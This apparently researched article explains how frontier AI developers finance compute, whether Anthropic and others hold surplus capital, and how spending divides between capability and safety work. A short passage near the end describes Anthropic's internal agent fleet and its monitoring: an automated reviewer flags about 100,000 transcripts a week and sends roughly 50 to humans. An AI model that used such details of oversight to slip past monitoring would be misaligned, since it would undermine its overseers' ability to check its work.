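# Capital allocation and investment pressure at frontier AI developers

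## How frontier AI developers are financed

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI are standalone companies, while Google, Meta and SpaceX develop these models within much larger businesses. The biggest cost is compute, the computing capacity needed to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Developers have to order it long before it earns them any revenue. Anthropic made its first operating profit only in the second quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), and OpenAI still runs at a loss. Both firms have therefore relied largely on outside funding, a substantial part of it from the companies that sell them chips and rent them data centres.

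### Where the money comes from

The simplest way to raise money is to sell shares. A share is a portion of ownership, usually with a vote attached. The company never has to pay the buyer back, but each new share reduces the percentage that existing owners hold. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion "pre-money", meaning before the new cash was added. With the cash, the company was worth $840 billion, so $110 billion bought about 13% of it. More investors joined, and the round ended at $122 billion. How much a company can raise, and at what valuation, depends on what investors will accept. In November, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion,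 according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, often at a price agreed in advance. If the company does badly, the lender can keep the loan and is entitled to repayment before shareholders. If it does well, the shares can be worth far more than the loan. Amazon received convertible notes when it funded Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and they convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83. Each $1,000 that Amazon lent at the lower conversion price therefore converts into about 478 shares, worth nearly $40,000 at the public offering price.

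Whether an investor's deal fixes the dollar amount or the number of shares matters a lot when the share price changes. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two kinds of deal at Anthropic's listing. Seven suppliers had promised to invest $26 billion at the offering price. At $83 a share, they received 313 million shares, instead of the 351 million they would have received at the middle of the expected price range. Amazon's remaining notes carried a claim on 1.84 billion shares regardless of the price, so its claim was worth $153 billion at $83, compared with $136 billion at the middle of the range.

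When a company's shares gain value, so does the stake it owes holders of notes like these, and accounting rules make it record the increase as a loss. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 to this kind of charge, which took no cash out of the business. The operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue, was $693 million. Headlines about AI losses may refer to either figure.

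With an ordinary loan the borrower owes the money and the interest however things turn out, and the lender gets no share of a success. Lenders like steady profits, which the stand-alone developers have not had. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that the company hopes to become "investment grade", the rating for borrowers who seem unlikely to default, and would like to use debt at some point, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported. For now, a lot of the borrowing happens one step away, at the companies that build for the developers:

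- The cloud company Oracle raised about $10 billion in stock and $10 billion in debt in November, and then declared its data-centre contract with OpenAI fully funded, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.
- A separate company bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. It carries about $35 billion of debt, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that, as Cape Fear Advisors, in another instalment of *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, pieced together from other firms' filings.
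- Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that piles up at 9% a year in place of cash payments. At that rate a dollar of rent becomes a debt of about $1.54 after five years.

Customer revenue is the only funding on this list that gives nobody a claim on the company's future, but it can fall quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to how much they use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

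These categories overlap when the investor is also a supplier. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Amazon's cloud is also a sales channel for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which develop competing models. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

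Sceptics call this circular financing because the developer spends the supplier's money with the supplier, which books it as sales. This can make demand look healthier than it is. The concern is fair, but Amazon is financing only part of Anthropic's spending with it. Amazon may invest another $20 billion and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion of further financing. With the $13 billion, that would total up to $48 billion, less than half of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. The rest must come from other investors or paying customers.

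### What the money buys

Compute has three main uses. A training run produces a new model through a very long calculation spread over many thousands of chips. Research experiments are mostly smaller runs in which staff test an idea, such as a new training method or a new way of checking a model's behaviour, before committing a full training run to it. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Inference costs rise with every customer, while the cost of a training run doesn't depend on how many people use the model.

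Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and related infrastructure in the first half of 2026. About $2.4 billion of that went to serving paying customers, as Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and at most $640 million more went to free access to Claude. At least $5.9 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The last two amounts are estimates. Anthropic uses one pool of compute for everything and hasn't published how it divides that pool, so nobody outside the company can tell how much went to training new models and how much to experiments.

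The rest of the money goes on expenses common to technology companies. Staff are expensive, and developers pay them partly in shares. Sales costs include the cut that cloud partners keep. Security spending covers protecting the models, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the whole product. Developers can pay for buildings, power and chips directly or through rent. For example, Oracle and OpenAI plan 4.5 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in the United States, on top of their first site in Texas.

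How a firm divides this money matters for safety because the same dollars, chips and researchers can be put to different uses. A firm can use a block of chips to make its next model more capable (capability spending), or to test whether its current model behaves deceptively or make that model harder to misuse (safety spending). It can also use the chips to serve customers, or not rent them and keep the cash. Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose existential risks. If that is right, how much goes to each use, and in what order, could affect how well anyone understands a powerful model before the public gets it. Whether more money would buy more safety, and whether a firm under commercial pressure is free to spend it that way, are separate questions.

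### Expenses, investments and promises

A company can pay for the same chips in several ways, and its accounts treat each differently. An operating expense is a cost of running the business now, such as salaries, electricity or this year's rent on a data centre. A capital investment (or capital expenditure) buys something that lasts for years. The accounts spread its cost over its working life, regardless of when the company pays, and this is called depreciation. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy capacity or equipment later. The numbers in the table are invented.

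| What the firm does this year | When cash leaves | When the cost reduces profit |
|---|---|---|
| Rents capacity for the year at $2 billion (operating expense) | $2 billion this year | $2 billion this year |
| Buys chips for $10 billion that will last five years (capital investment) | $10 billion this year | $2 billion a year for five years |
| Signs up to rent $2 billion of capacity a year for five years, starting in two years' time (purchase commitment) | Nothing for two years, then $2 billion a year | Nothing for two years, then $2 billion a year |

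This is how a company can report a healthy profit while its bank balance falls. To track cash, analysts look at free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus investment in long-lived assets.

Free cash flow doesn't capture the purchase commitments in the third row. Anthropic's minimum commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and the company books the expense only as the capacity arrives. Some contracts are more binding than others. Anthropic must pay Amazon for any shortfall in the cloud use it promised. Its deal for Nvidia chips with SpaceX's AI arm could cost up to $120.5 billion, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. The sum of the two is therefore a poor measure of what Anthropic is obliged to spend.

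### Stand-alone developers and developers inside groups

A stand-alone developer has no other business to cover its losses. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, before counting $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to CNBC figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned, and it has to keep persuading outsiders to fund the difference.

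Google's AI work is part of its parent company, Alphabet, which took in $127.6 billion in the same quarter. Advertising alone brought in $82 billion, according to Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026). Alphabet can use some of this money to fund Gemini's developers without raising money from outside investors, but the developers have to compete with the rest of the group for it.

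Even Alphabet's operations no longer generate enough cash to cover its capital spending, which at $51.4 billion came to 121% of its operating cash flow, as Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of stock during the quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Both kinds of developer now raise money from outside investors and lenders. Alphabet's existing businesses still generate more than $40 billion of cash a quarter, and its shortfall comes from how much it has chosen to build, whereas OpenAI's arises in its operations, including research.

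### What a stock market listing changes

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and those shares then trade on a stock exchange. In the United States, the company must first register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, using Form S-1. Anthropic announced its confidential draft S-1 in June 2026. It published the form on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November.

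The first effect of the IPO is new money. Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), which comes to about $79 billion before fees. The suppliers' $26 billion was in addition to this. The founders also sold about 23 million of their own shares in the offering and received the proceeds themselves. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company gets nothing from shares that existing holders sell. Anthropic also receives no cash when investors later trade shares with one another.

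The second effect is disclosure, because a listed company has to publish regular accounts and describe its major contracts and risks. In its S-1, which ran to about 400 pages, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. OpenAI doesn't have to publish anything comparable, and outsiders learn its quarterly figures mostly from press reports of what it told investors. The detailed evidence on how a stand-alone developer spends its money therefore comes largely from Anthropic.

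A listing also gives a company a daily share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. The close put the company's market value at about $1.3 trillion on the shares then outstanding, or $1.8 trillion "fully diluted", according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The fully diluted figure includes shares not yet issued that noteholders and staff have a right to receive. Daily trading brings the company no cash, but the price determines the terms on which it can sell more shares later and the value of the shares it pays its staff with. Intropic, a firm that tracks index funds, estimates that funds that copy a market index, without judging the companies in it, will buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

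Finally, a listing lets staff sell their shares on the public market. Employees of a private company may be rich on paper but have no easy way to turn their shares into cash, except in occasional sales that the company arranges. Reporters expect Anthropic's listing to create thousands of paper millionaires, who will need a salary much less.

Alphabet and Meta have been publicly traded for years, and SpaceX listed in June 2026. OpenAI may follow as early as 2027. All five of these developers would then have a public share price.

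## What surplus capital is, and whether these firms have it

According to Understanding AI, at the end of June 2026, before its listing, Anthropic held more cash than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. It has also signed some of the largest purchase contracts on record, so it's not clear that any of this cash is surplus.

Surplus capital is the money a firm holds beyond what its obligations, a prudent reserve and its already approved plans require. To measure it, you first have to pick a period. Take the cash the firm has now, add what it expects to collect from customers during that period, and subtract:

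- payments that fall due under contracts, debts and tax bills
- spending that management has approved but not yet contracted for, such as new hires and planned research
- a reserve against bad luck

Surplus capital is money a firm could put to a new use without breaking a commitment or dropping an approved project. Whether a firm has any can depend on the length of the period considered. It also depends on management, which decides which projects to approve. A firm with a $50 billion surplus can use it all up by approving a $50 billion data centre, so the surplus should be measured before that decision.

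### Figures that look like surplus

Calculating surplus capital starts with cash on hand, but a firm may owe much of that cash next month. Some reports use a broader figure called liquidity. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays reporting by Fortune, put Anthropic's liquidity at $146.6 billion on 30 September. About $15 billion of that was unused bank credit, which Anthropic would have to repay if it drew on it.

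Free cash flow describes a past period, so it doesn't show how much a firm has saved or what bills it is about to face. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion. He also points out that the company had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion, so it had spent only about $10 billion more than it earned. Those figures are strong, but most of the compute Anthropic has ordered hasn't arrived yet.

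Accounting profit can move by tens of billions without any cash changing hands, as Anthropic's did in 2026. A high valuation isn't spare money either, because it brings in cash only when the company sells new shares. Investors were discussing a value of $2 trillion for Anthropic in early October, and the offering price implied about $1.5 trillion, according to The Tech Portal. The lower valuation didn't reduce the cash Anthropic already had, although selling the same number of shares at the higher value would have raised more.

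### Anthropic's cash and its bills

Anthropic had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments on 30 September, The Tech Portal reported from the amended prospectus. The new shares in the listing added about $79.4 billion before fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), and the suppliers' private placement added $26 billion. Together, the three amounts come to about $237.2 billion before fees.

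Reuters, in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, reported commitments totalling $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within 12 months of 30 September. The $237.2 billion would cover the first year's commitments about 3.4 times, but only about 26% of the total.

On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that its underwriters, the banks running the sale, had used their option to buy another 147 million shares. This took the company's proceeds from the public offering to about $91.6 billion before fees, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). With the placement and the September cash, Anthropic's total rose slightly to about $249.4 billion, ignoring whatever it earned or spent in October and November.

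The Standard also reported that Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion of the commitments by the end of 2030. Substantially all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Those dates allow a rough timetable:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year | Running total | Share of running total that $249.4bn covers |
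|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8bn | $69.8bn | $69.8bn | 357% |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7bn | $116bn | $447.5bn | 56% |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9bn | $30bn | $895.4bn | 28% |

Anthropic's current funds leave it with a large surplus over one year but none over ten. Its bills are heaviest between late 2027 and 2030. If the bills were spread evenly within each period, and Anthropic had no revenue or other costs, its money would run out around April 2029.

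Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $81 billion on 31 October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). In the third quarter it took in $17 billion, spent about $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, and lost $567 million. If revenue stayed at October's pace, other costs stayed the same and Anthropic bought no compute beyond its contracts, its compute costs would still rise from about $40 billion a year to about $70 billion. It would then lose roughly $20 billion over the next year, or about 8% of what it holds.

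How much of the rest counts as surplus depends on how cautious the board is about reserves. A board that wanted to cover two years of compute bills without any revenue would set aside about $186 billion, leaving $63 billion before salaries and other costs. If it wanted to cover three years, it would be about $53 billion short. Few firms would hold themselves to either standard, but outsiders can't check the board's judgement about how much to reserve, and they can't see all of Anthropic's approved plans.

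Observer reports that part of the proceeds from the placement will pay taxes on employees' stock awards. Google's $10 billion purchase reduces what Google still had to invest under an earlier agreement, and AMD's purchase also counts towards an earlier promise. These two investors have therefore mostly brought forward money that Anthropic could already expect.

Over the longer term, the main uncertainty is revenue growth. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five compute deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue and about a quarter more than its October run rate. If the run rate kept growing by $10 billion a month, it would reach about $200 billion by the end of October 2027, and the contracts would look manageable. Understanding AI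 considers the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is close to saturation, in which case Anthropic could struggle to pay for the capacity it has ordered.

### Why the press reported such different totals

Reports available in the autumn of 2026 put Anthropic's commitments at anywhere from $518 billion to $901 billion. The reports came from different dates, and journalists counted different contracts.

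The $518 billion figure came from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* breaks down the total. Contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, plus leases of Broadcom-related equipment, came to $413.7 billion, which is the roughly 80% that Reuters described as firm. For nearly all of this, Anthropic either had to pay even if it didn't use the capacity or had no general right to cancel. Another $84.5 billion was the most it might spend with xAI, SpaceX's AI arm, and it could cancel most of that with 90 days' notice. The remaining $20 billion or so was for capacity it expected to get from AMD.

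Anthropic left the total blank in the first public version, on 26 October, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. MarketWatch reached $807 billion. IBTimes UK reported that estimate but warned against treating it as a measure of fixed liabilities, because it mixes commitments with potential spending. In the New York Times article *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) also wrote that the contracts could total $807 billion, including the cancellable SpaceX deal, whose maximum cost had by then grown to $120.5 billion.

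Fortune calculated a much lower figure from the prospectus. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* relays Fortune's count of $417 billion in agreements with compute suppliers, plus $125 billion to $150 billion of reserved capacity that should become available between 2028 and 2031. The two newsrooms' figures differed by at least $240 billion.

On 2 November, Anthropic disclosed the figure it had left blank. It had $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, substantially all for compute and infrastructure, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reported. By the day of the listing, the disclosed figure was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The update hardly changes the calculation above.

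Which total to use depends on the question. The firm contracts matter most for judging whether Anthropic could go bust. They would come to about $716 billion if the 80% share from September still held in November, but the mix of contracts has changed since September and the true share could be quite different. For measuring surplus, a contract that Anthropic can cancel still counts as an approved plan until Anthropic decides to cancel it. Anthropic could create a surplus later by cancelling such contracts and giving up the capacity.

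### The $104 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The Associated Press, in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, attributed $94 billion of the loss to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements. The operating loss was $1.3 billion, and other financing items and taxes account for the rest. The net loss therefore does not mean that Anthropic spent $104 billion more than it earned, which would have made a surplus unlikely by any definition.

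Most of this is the rising value of convertible notes such as Amazon's, which Anthropic has to record as a loss. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of these notes, according to Mint's *Explained*, and Asianet Newsable put Amazon's whole stake in Anthropic at about $159 billion at the offering price. When Amazon converts the notes, Anthropic will issue new shares instead of paying cash, which will reduce the other shareholders' percentage of the company.

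The charge grew with the company's success, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A fall in the valuation would have produced a paper gain just as raising money was getting harder. The cash balance is a better guide to the company's finances. Anthropic had about $132 billion at the end of June and $131.8 billion at the end of September, despite reporting a net loss of $23.3 billion for that quarter.

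### OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta

OpenAI's position is harder to measure because it doesn't publish a balance sheet, but its losses allow a rough estimate. Its adjusted operating loss is almost $44 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. Its November funding round, which Nairametrics put at $11 billion and other outlets at $15 billion, would cover three to four months of that. The $122 billion round earlier in the year would cover a little under three years, if investors had paid all of it at once and OpenAI hadn't spent any yet. So OpenAI may well have enough money for the next 12 months, but it needs that money for existing operations, and its revenue doesn't cover what it spends.

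OpenAI's longer-term plans leave even less room for a surplus. A projection from late 2025 put its 2028 operating loss at $74 billion, about three-quarters of that year's expected revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. That implies revenue of about $100 billion and costs of more than $170 billion. At the time OpenAI also planned $1.4 trillion of compute, about ten times what it raised in the two 2026 rounds. These figures are a year old, and OpenAI's partners are meant to share some of the construction costs, as with the $500 billion Stargate project. Even so, OpenAI's plans depend on money that investors haven't yet agreed to provide, so it's hard to conclude that it has a surplus.

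Alphabet fails the test in a different way. It had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June, but in the third quarter its capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations by about $9 billion. It raised $41 billion in debt and stock, over four times that shortfall, so it was also funding other things or adding to its reserves. Its approved plans use all the cash it generates and some of its investors' money. But if it had halved its capital spending that quarter, it would have had about $17 billion of operating cash left.

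Google's stake in Anthropic, which Asianet Newsable valued at about $147 billion at the offering price, can count towards a surplus if Google can sell it within the chosen period. But large holders have agreed not to sell some of their shares for up to a year, and Google would have trouble selling such a big stake quickly without pushing the price down.

Meta also funds its models from an advertising business, so the same analysis applies. When such a company sells shares to help pay for data centres, it has no surplus under its current plans. It may still be able to create one by building less, unless it has already signed contracts for the buildings and chips.

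### Cash as insurance

The basic case for a large reserve is that a developer's revenue can fall much faster than its bills. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At October's pace, losing all five would reduce the company's revenue by about $20 billion a year, without a matching drop in its minimum payments to Amazon.

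Outside funding also tends to become scarce when firms most need it. Chip and cloud companies came under pressure in the weeks before Anthropic's listing as investors worried about valuations and costs. Anthropic warned in its amended filing that some of its partners might fail to raise the money for the chips it expects to use, according to The Standard. If that happened, Anthropic would have a better chance of finding the capacity elsewhere if it had cash of its own. UA.News reports that Anthropic expects the listing to give it more freedom in choosing equipment and sources of funding.

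There is also a precautionary argument, which matters more for safety. A firm with a large reserve can afford to stop. If Anthropic found a dangerous flaw and had to withdraw its models for six months, it would lose about $40 billion of revenue at October's pace, and most of its costs would continue. With $249 billion, it could survive that without raising money. OpenAI would lose about $20 billion of revenue over six months, on top of the roughly $22 billion it was already losing. Unless it had enough saved, it would have to go to investors while its products were off the market, and they might well make a quick relaunch a condition of funding.

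The usual objection to big reserves is that idle money earns very little. Anthropic's cash earned more than $1 billion in interest in the first half of 2026, which is small beside what shareholders hope to gain from its growth. Shareholders who want interest income can buy government bonds themselves. Economists also worry that managers with plenty of cash no longer have to justify their projects to anyone. At an AI developer, managers who don't need outside approval can pay for a long safety delay, but they can just as easily pay for an enormous training run.

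A developer can also protect itself against bad luck by signing contracts that are easy to leave, but these cost more. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reported that Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments in the third quarter, at a much higher cost than multiyear deals, and that Anthropic named this as a main reason for its return to an operating loss. A developer that commits for ten years gets cheaper capacity but needs a bigger reserve to be safe.

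The weakest point in the precautionary case is that a reserve can fund a pause only if management leaves it alone until then, and management may not. Suppliers who want long contracts find a firm with cash a more attractive customer, and each new contract commits part of the reserve to future payments. Anthropic says it may use the listing money for operating expenses, compute and infrastructure, hiring and keeping staff, possible acquisitions and general corporate purposes. That wording is broad enough that it could keep $100 billion in case it needs to stop, or spend it all on chips.

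## How the money is divided, and how much goes to safety

Economists have a standard rule for dividing a budget between competing uses, which is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a firm has $6 billion for research and spends it in blocks of $1 billion. Each extra block achieves less than the one before, in whatever units the firm cares about:

| Use | 1st block | 2nd block | 3rd block | 4th block | 5th block |
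|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Safety research | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The firm should buy the six most valuable blocks, which puts $4 billion into capability and $2 billion into safety. Moving the last capability block to safety would give up 4 to gain 3. In general, money is well divided when the last dollar in each use has the same marginal return, because otherwise the firm could gain by moving a dollar from the weaker use to the stronger one. In symbols, if V₁(x₁) is the value of spending x₁ on the first use, and so on for the others, the best division of a fixed budget has V₁′(x₁) = V₂′(x₂) = V₃′(x₃), where the dash marks the value of one more dollar. (With blocks as large as $1 billion, the returns match only roughly.)

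Average returns don't show where the next billion should go. Both uses in the table achieve 7 per billion on average, but a seventh billion would achieve 3 in safety and only 2 in capability. The rule doesn't set any particular share for safety. The one-third comes entirely from the numbers in the table, and a shareholder and a member of the public might fill in the second row very differently.

### Why developers can apply the rule only roughly

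No developer has a table like this, because the return on research becomes clear only after the money is spent, and sometimes not even then. With capability research, a firm can at least see whether the new model scores or sells better. Safety research succeeds when it prevents a harm, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether that harm would have happened without it.

Anthropic also buys its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so each month it is mostly dividing a fixed stock of chips. According to its filing, customers want more compute than the company has, so a chip used for an experiment could have earned revenue instead.

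In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers, yet it used most of its compute for other things. If an extra dollar spent on serving would have earned anything like that average, Anthropic must expect a dollar of research compute to bring in several dollars later, or else value the research for other reasons. The return on that extra dollar could be much lower, though, because additional customers may pay less or take time to find.

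Staff time is often scarcer than cash or chips, because people still have to choose the experiments and judge the results, and more chips would give them more to review. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated system reviews the agents' work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Only the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

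### What the compute budgets look like

The most detailed breakdown of a frontier developer's research compute is an estimate for 2024 by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the industry. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference. The accounts also showed $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which puts actual 2024 spending at $2 billion for research compute and about $5 billion for training and research compute together.

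Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, the ones that produced models OpenAI released or announced. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip ($1.50 to $3). For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $346 million. Final training runs for all the models cost about $500 million, roughly a tenth of spending on research and development compute. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, unreleased models and other research.

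Those figures rely on projections for the last quarter of 2024, and they leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. But OpenAI isn't the only developer where final runs account for a small share. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) applied the same method to two Chinese developers that had just listed in Hong Kong, and estimated the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its video models. Three companies are a small sample, but the results suggest that the headline cost of training a model is a poor guide to what its developer spends on research.

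Anthropic's filing allows a rough comparison with OpenAI, using Tom's Hardware's estimates for the parts that Anthropic doesn't disclose:

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | about $6.8bn | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Serving users, paying and free | about 26% | at most 49% | at most 34% |
| Training and research (for Anthropic, also internal use) | about 74% | at least 51% | at least 66% |

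Serving took a smaller share of Anthropic's compute even as the company's revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years. The cost of serving fell sharply relative to revenue, and spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold.

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, The Indian Express reported. The third-quarter bill was bigger than those of the previous two quarters combined, according to Sacra, and came to about 58% of revenue. In 2025, compute made up $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

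OpenAI's 2024 split may well be out of date. According to a later Epoch AI analysis, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That is more than seven times the 2024 total. OpenAI's unpublished 2025 accounts, reported in the press, show total costs of $34 billion. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Outsiders don't have a reliable total for the developers inside Google and Meta. Epoch AI's first guess is "roughly half" of the parent company's compute.

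### What counts as safety spending

None of these breakdowns has a line for safety. Adding one requires deciding what counts as safety spending. A broad definition includes all spending meant to reduce harm from AI systems. A narrow definition includes only work the firm would not do for commercial reasons alone. Many activities fall between the two.

Spending on training models to follow instructions is probably the hardest to classify. A model that does what people ask is less likely to do something harmful that nobody asked for. It's also a much better product, so any developer would pay for this training even if it didn't care about safety. On the narrow definition, this spending mostly doesn't count as safety.

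Misuse classifiers are smaller models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, such as weapons instructions. Any firm would want a basic version to avoid scandals and lawsuits. A stricter version also blocks some legitimate biologists, who may switch to a competitor. The narrow definition counts only the extra strictness, and most of its cost is lost sales, which don't appear in any budget.

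Some cybersecurity spending also goes beyond what the business needs. A developer has a strong commercial reason to stop rivals from stealing its model, but defending against a determined foreign government costs far more, and the public would bear much of the harm if that defence failed.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal calculations represent. Little of their work helps sell products today, so most of it passes the narrow test, although it can also help engineers find faults in training. Evaluations before release are more mixed, because a test of a model's hacking skill measures abilities that the firm could sell and a criminal could misuse.

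The choice of definition matters a great deal. Take an invented firm with a research and product budget of $1 billion:

| Activity | What the firm spends | What it would spend for commercial reasons alone | Narrow safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | $100m | $100m | $0 |
| Misuse classifiers | $40m | $30m | $10m |
| Cybersecurity | $60m | $55m | $5m |
| Interpretability research | $20m | $5m | $15m |
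| Evaluations before release | $30m | $20m | $10m |
| Total | $250m | $210m | $40m |

The firm could truthfully say it spends 25% of its budget on safety, and a critic could truthfully say 4%. The 25% falls to 15% without the instruction training, and to 5% if only interpretability and evaluations count.

The narrow definition is closer to what most people want to know, which is how much the firm gives up for safety. But nobody can observe the third column, and it changes with the law. If a government made the evaluations compulsory, the firm would have to do them to stay in business, and its narrow safety spending would fall by $10 million even though the work stayed the same.

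One way around this is to choose a rule that outsiders can apply, even if it's sometimes unfair. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose one for a scheme that would slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities. They count doubtful cases as capability work, because a company under such a limit would try to relabel whatever it could. They accept that the rule will catch some work that doesn't speed up AI. They don't go as far as counting everything an AI company does as capability work, which would be the simplest rule, partly because they think companies should be free to use their remaining compute to improve safety.

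### What developers disclose and outsiders estimate

The best disclosure so far comes from Anthropic, which announced in September 2026 that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. This work includes alignment (getting models to act as people intend), interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Reuters added that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and therefore considers its figures conservative.

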